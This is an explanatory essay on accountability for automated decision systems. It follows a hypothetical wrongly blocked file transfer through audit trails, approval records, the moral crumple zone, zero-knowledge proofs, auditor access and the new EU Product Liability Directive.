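| Analyst who set the weights | Counting content at 0.5 without testing it | Record of when the weights took effect, and on whose proposal |
| Whoever chose the threshold | Setting it at 0.60 | Record of the change and its approval |
| Manager who accepted the error rate | Expecting wrong blocks and going ahead | Signed approval or waiver |
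| Reviewer | Taking two days to release the file | Times when the appeal arrived and the reviewer opened it |

The decision record and the reviewer's later entry identify the model version and the reviewer. They include the weights and threshold but not who chose them, and they don't mention the manager.

Asking whose choice caused the block doesn't narrow down who should answer for it, because a slightly lower content score, slightly different weights or a threshold of 0.62 would each have let the file through. Everyone involved can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

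It is more useful to ask whether each of them did what they were supposed to do. The supplier may have warned the company that version 4.2 gives files full of digits scores that are too high. The reviewer had ten days to answer the appeal and took two. To judge this, an investigator needs the warnings, instructions and approvals in force on 14 May, none of which is specific to a single transfer.

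Of the 500 transfers that scored from 0.60 to just under 0.70 that month, 300 were harmless. The check therefore blocked about ten harmless transfers a day while following its settings exactly. Either somebody decided that this was acceptable or nobody considered it. The decision log looks the same in both cases, so adding more decision records wouldn't show who is responsible.

### Recording approvals beside technical events

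*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping human decisions about a system in the same log as its technical events. Software records the technical events automatically, for example when a new version goes live or somebody changes a setting. People record their decisions as approvals, waivers or attestations. An approval authorises something, such as a new version. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or within a limited scope. An attestation formally states something, such as that an evaluation is complete.

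Each of these human entries records the decision's owner, the reason for it, and what it applies to, and links to evidence such as a test report. All entries share the same identifiers, so an auditor can put them in one timeline and see whether a change came before or after its approval.

Suppose the company used a threshold of 0.50 until the end of April and moved to 0.60 on 1 May. Its record of the change might read:

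| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | No. 18: threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 for all customers |
| Proposed by | Analyst (named), 20 April 2026 |
| Evidence | Blind review of March files from every score band; 40 of 500 harmful at 0.5 to 0.6, 80 of 200 at 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Expected result | About 400 false blocks and 200 missed harms a month, instead of 1,320 and 120 |
| Rejected alternative | 0.70, with about 100 false blocks and 400 missed harms |
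| Judgement of costs | One missed harm counts as nine false blocks |
| Approved by | Head of operations (named), 24 April |
| Limits | Valid for content model 4.2 only |
| Waiver | No separate test on Polish files until 30 June |
| Next review | 31 July, or earlier if the content model changes |
| Took effect | 1 May, 00:00 UTC (entry written by the settings software) |

The customer was blocked because the head of operations rejected a threshold of 0.70, accepting about 300 more false blocks a month to stop 200 more harmful transfers. She can ask for a defence of that choice. The move to 0.60 didn't cause the block, since the old threshold would also have blocked her score of 0.61. If the record had listed only the new setting, an investigator might have questioned the wrong decision.

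Software can check some of this automatically by flagging any change of settings that no earlier approval covers. If the company upgrades the content model in June and keeps the threshold, every later block falls outside the approval. Each decision record should therefore cite change 18 as well as the number 0.60. The expected results also make the July review harder to manipulate. If new samples suggest 700 false blocks a month, the head of operations has to explain the difference. The same form works for new weights, with test results on later data as evidence.

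Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version that asks approvers for their reasons and the limits of the approval. They haven't studied how auditors would use it, and they leave open whether such a log changes anyone's behaviour. A hash chain alone can't reveal that a log has been cut short, though they say replaying the chain would. An approver who regrets a signature has a reason to remove it, so approvals need outside checkpoints as much as decisions do. An approval can also be a formality, like the 1.2-second medical reviews described earlier.

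The supplier's own log contains its reasons for releasing version 4.2. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish a signed pointer to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the version number. The company's auditor could then confirm that the entry exists without reading confidential material. When agents from several organisations work together, someone also has to keep their logs consistent. In an international report on AI safety research and the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assign this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

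### From records to consequences

Nian and colleagues define accountability by what an auditor can determine, so their claim that it requires auditability is true almost by definition. Ojewale and colleagues draw a fuller definition from earlier research, in which accountability requires identifiable actors, some way to question them, and the possibility of consequences.

By that standard, an organisation can be accountable without a log. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal reached its decision without learning how the chatbot had produced the wrong answer. The file-transfer company could likewise promise to pay €50 for every harmless file it delays. To claim the money, the customer would need only the reviewer's finding that her file was harmless. The company would still need its records to work out which of the six parties in the table should change something.

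A company can also keep good records and face no consequences for what they show. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency can be disconnected from power, so that people see a problem but can't make anyone fix it. Suppose the company publishes change 18 and customers learn that 40% of its blocks are wrong. If they can't easily switch to another service and no regulator steps in, the company can leave the threshold where it is.

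This argument limits what records can achieve, but they are still useful, because without them even a regulator with strong powers would have to take the company's word. The gap in change 18 is that nobody can overrule the head of operations. The company could let a panel that includes customers suspend a threshold, and could log each suspension request, the answer and what happened afterwards.

Records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the system, even if the operator had little control over it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

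A log can make this worse because it usually records the person or component closest to the decision best. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the records from Aegis, their tool for checking agents' actions, identify the immediate executor but only part of the chain behind it. If the reviewer had upheld the customer's block, the log would have shown her name and her mistake, but not that the company gave her 80 cases that day or that her screen displayed the score before the file.

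The company should record the reviewers' caseload and screen design, and who approved them, just as it does for the threshold. An investigator could then compare reviewers who had the same caseload. If five of them each uphold about half of the false blocks they see, the caseload is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness.

Naming more people as responsible for a decision can leave nobody accountable. If seven managers sign change 18, each can claim to have relied on the other six. Naming a single owner for each decision avoids this, provided the owner had the authority and time to refuse.

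*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes how an operator can prove part of what it could prove with a log while keeping its rule secret. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule before it decides any cases. For each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company could prove that the weights and threshold it committed to on 1 May produce a block when applied to the scores of T-7731. The customer would know that the company hadn't invented a stricter rule for her, and a data thief wouldn't learn the weights or the threshold.

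The proof would succeed for her harmless file, because the company did follow its rule. It wouldn't show whether 0.60 was a sensible threshold or whether the file deserved a content score of 0.82. The company could extend the proof to the content model's calculation, which would take much more computation, but that would show only that the model produced the score. Kroll and colleagues treat applying rules consistently as a minimum and discuss separately how to design rules that don't discriminate. The proof also doesn't show who chose the rule, so the company would still need the record of change 18.

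### Why an operator might record less

Change 18 would be valuable evidence for a customer suing the company, because it shows that a named manager expected 400 false blocks a month and went ahead. A company that never estimated its false blocks would have no such document.

Suppose 100 customers sue, 30 of them with valid claims, and a full log would prove those 30 claims and defeat the other 70. Without a log, customers who have to prove their case might win only five. The company would then lose 30 cases if it kept the log and five if it didn't, so its lawyers might advise it to record less. If courts instead presumed that missing records would have supported the customer, the company would lose most of the 100 cases without a log and would want to keep one.

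An operator can record less without deleting anything. A manager can approve a change by phone, or the company can stop logging a field and cite privacy. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to include the logging settings and the retention policy, so removing a field from the log would at least leave a dated entry.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it riskier for a company to withhold its records. It counts software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of damage from defective products, even if no one was careless.

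The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it can't apply to the block of 14 May. Many summaries give the cutoff date as 9 December, as the original text did, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. A later update may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over 100,000 raw records might not be enough.

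She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
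| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or a link is likely | Defect, link or both |

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule penalises hiding a log more clearly than never keeping one. It covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company that recorded no component scores has none to disclose. The last presumption in the table may help the claimant, since missing records can make proof harder, but she must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A company that breaches the AI Act's logging duty might also breach a safety requirement, but courts will have to decide whether that duty is meant to prevent the damage in question.

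The directive's biggest limitation for blocked customers is the damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes

Neither a two-day delay nor a missed deadline for a benefits claim is one of these. A false block could qualify if, for example, a check stopped an alert from a medical device and the patient was harmed. Many harms that a check fails to stop also fall outside the directive, such as a leaked file, because leaking a file doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

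Where the directive does apply, it may encourage manufacturers to build systems that block more. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, such as failing to block something harmful. The directive's list of circumstances has no matching item for a safety product that blocks too much.

The directive determines which firm pays, not which employee was at fault. If a faulty content model makes the company's check defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the company or the model's supplier. The firm that pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law, for which it will need records of the model version, the scores and any warnings. The company can't limit the injured person's rights by contract, but it can waive its own right to recover money from a supplier that was a small firm when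 it put the component on the market.

Claimants have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The file-transfer company's plan deletes identities after six months and scores after two years. Those periods would be too short for a check that could injure someone. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written for makers of medicines and medical devices, advises them to review how they preserve evidence about safety and decision-making.

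Claimants can generally use these rules against a private company only once national law contains them, and the deadline for national laws was 9 December 2026. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. It didn't count Germany as finished, though A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland hadn't published a draft as of 4 December, according to Matheson.

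The national laws also differ, although the directive permits few departures. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties, so a German court could order the content model's supplier to disclose its test results even if the claimant had sued only the file-transfer company. A&O Shearman adds that a third party can refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and that the court doesn't presume a defect because of the refusal.

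The blocked customer would have to rely on other law. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025, which leaves most such claims to national law. She could sue under her contract, or claim compensation under the GDPR if the company broke data protection rules, but she wouldn't have the directive's presumptions. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

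### What an independent auditor needs

A court sees the log only after somebody sues. An independent auditor can examine the check earlier but needs more than a copy of the log.

The auditor must be free to choose the cases. If 400 of the month's 1,000 blocks are wrong, the company can pick 100 correct ones to show. If the auditor picks ten at random, there is about a 99.4% chance that at least one is wrong.

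The auditor must also be able to run the check on both recorded and new files. Replaying T-7731 may confirm the content score of 0.82, but the auditor may also want to know how the model scores 200 harmless training manuals, half of them in Polish. The supplier may hold the only copy of content model 4.2, so the company should secure access in its supply contract. A supplier that fears copying could let the auditor submit files without handing over the model. The auditor should include some files from May whose scores are on record, to check that the supplier is running the same version.

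Giving an auditor access to what the company didn't log is harder than sharing the log. The auditor needs the delivery system's records, proposals that nobody approved, and the history of the logging settings. If the company stopped recording account-history entries on 3 June, the auditor should be able to ask who decided that and why. Interviews can also reveal practices that the log doesn't record. For example, a reviewer might mention that staff clear the queue on Fridays by upholding every block that scored above 0.8.

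Companies don't always grant such access. Nian and colleagues cite research by Abeba Birhane and others on structural barriers that can deny auditors the access and resources they need. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and deployers, who may then control access to the evidence. They suggest logging each export of evidence to an auditor. This log would also help a later reader see what the auditor never received.

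The audit contract should prevent the head of operations from ending the audit or vetoing its findings. It should let the auditor report to the company's board and publish the results without personal data, and it should require the company to reply in writing by a fixed date.
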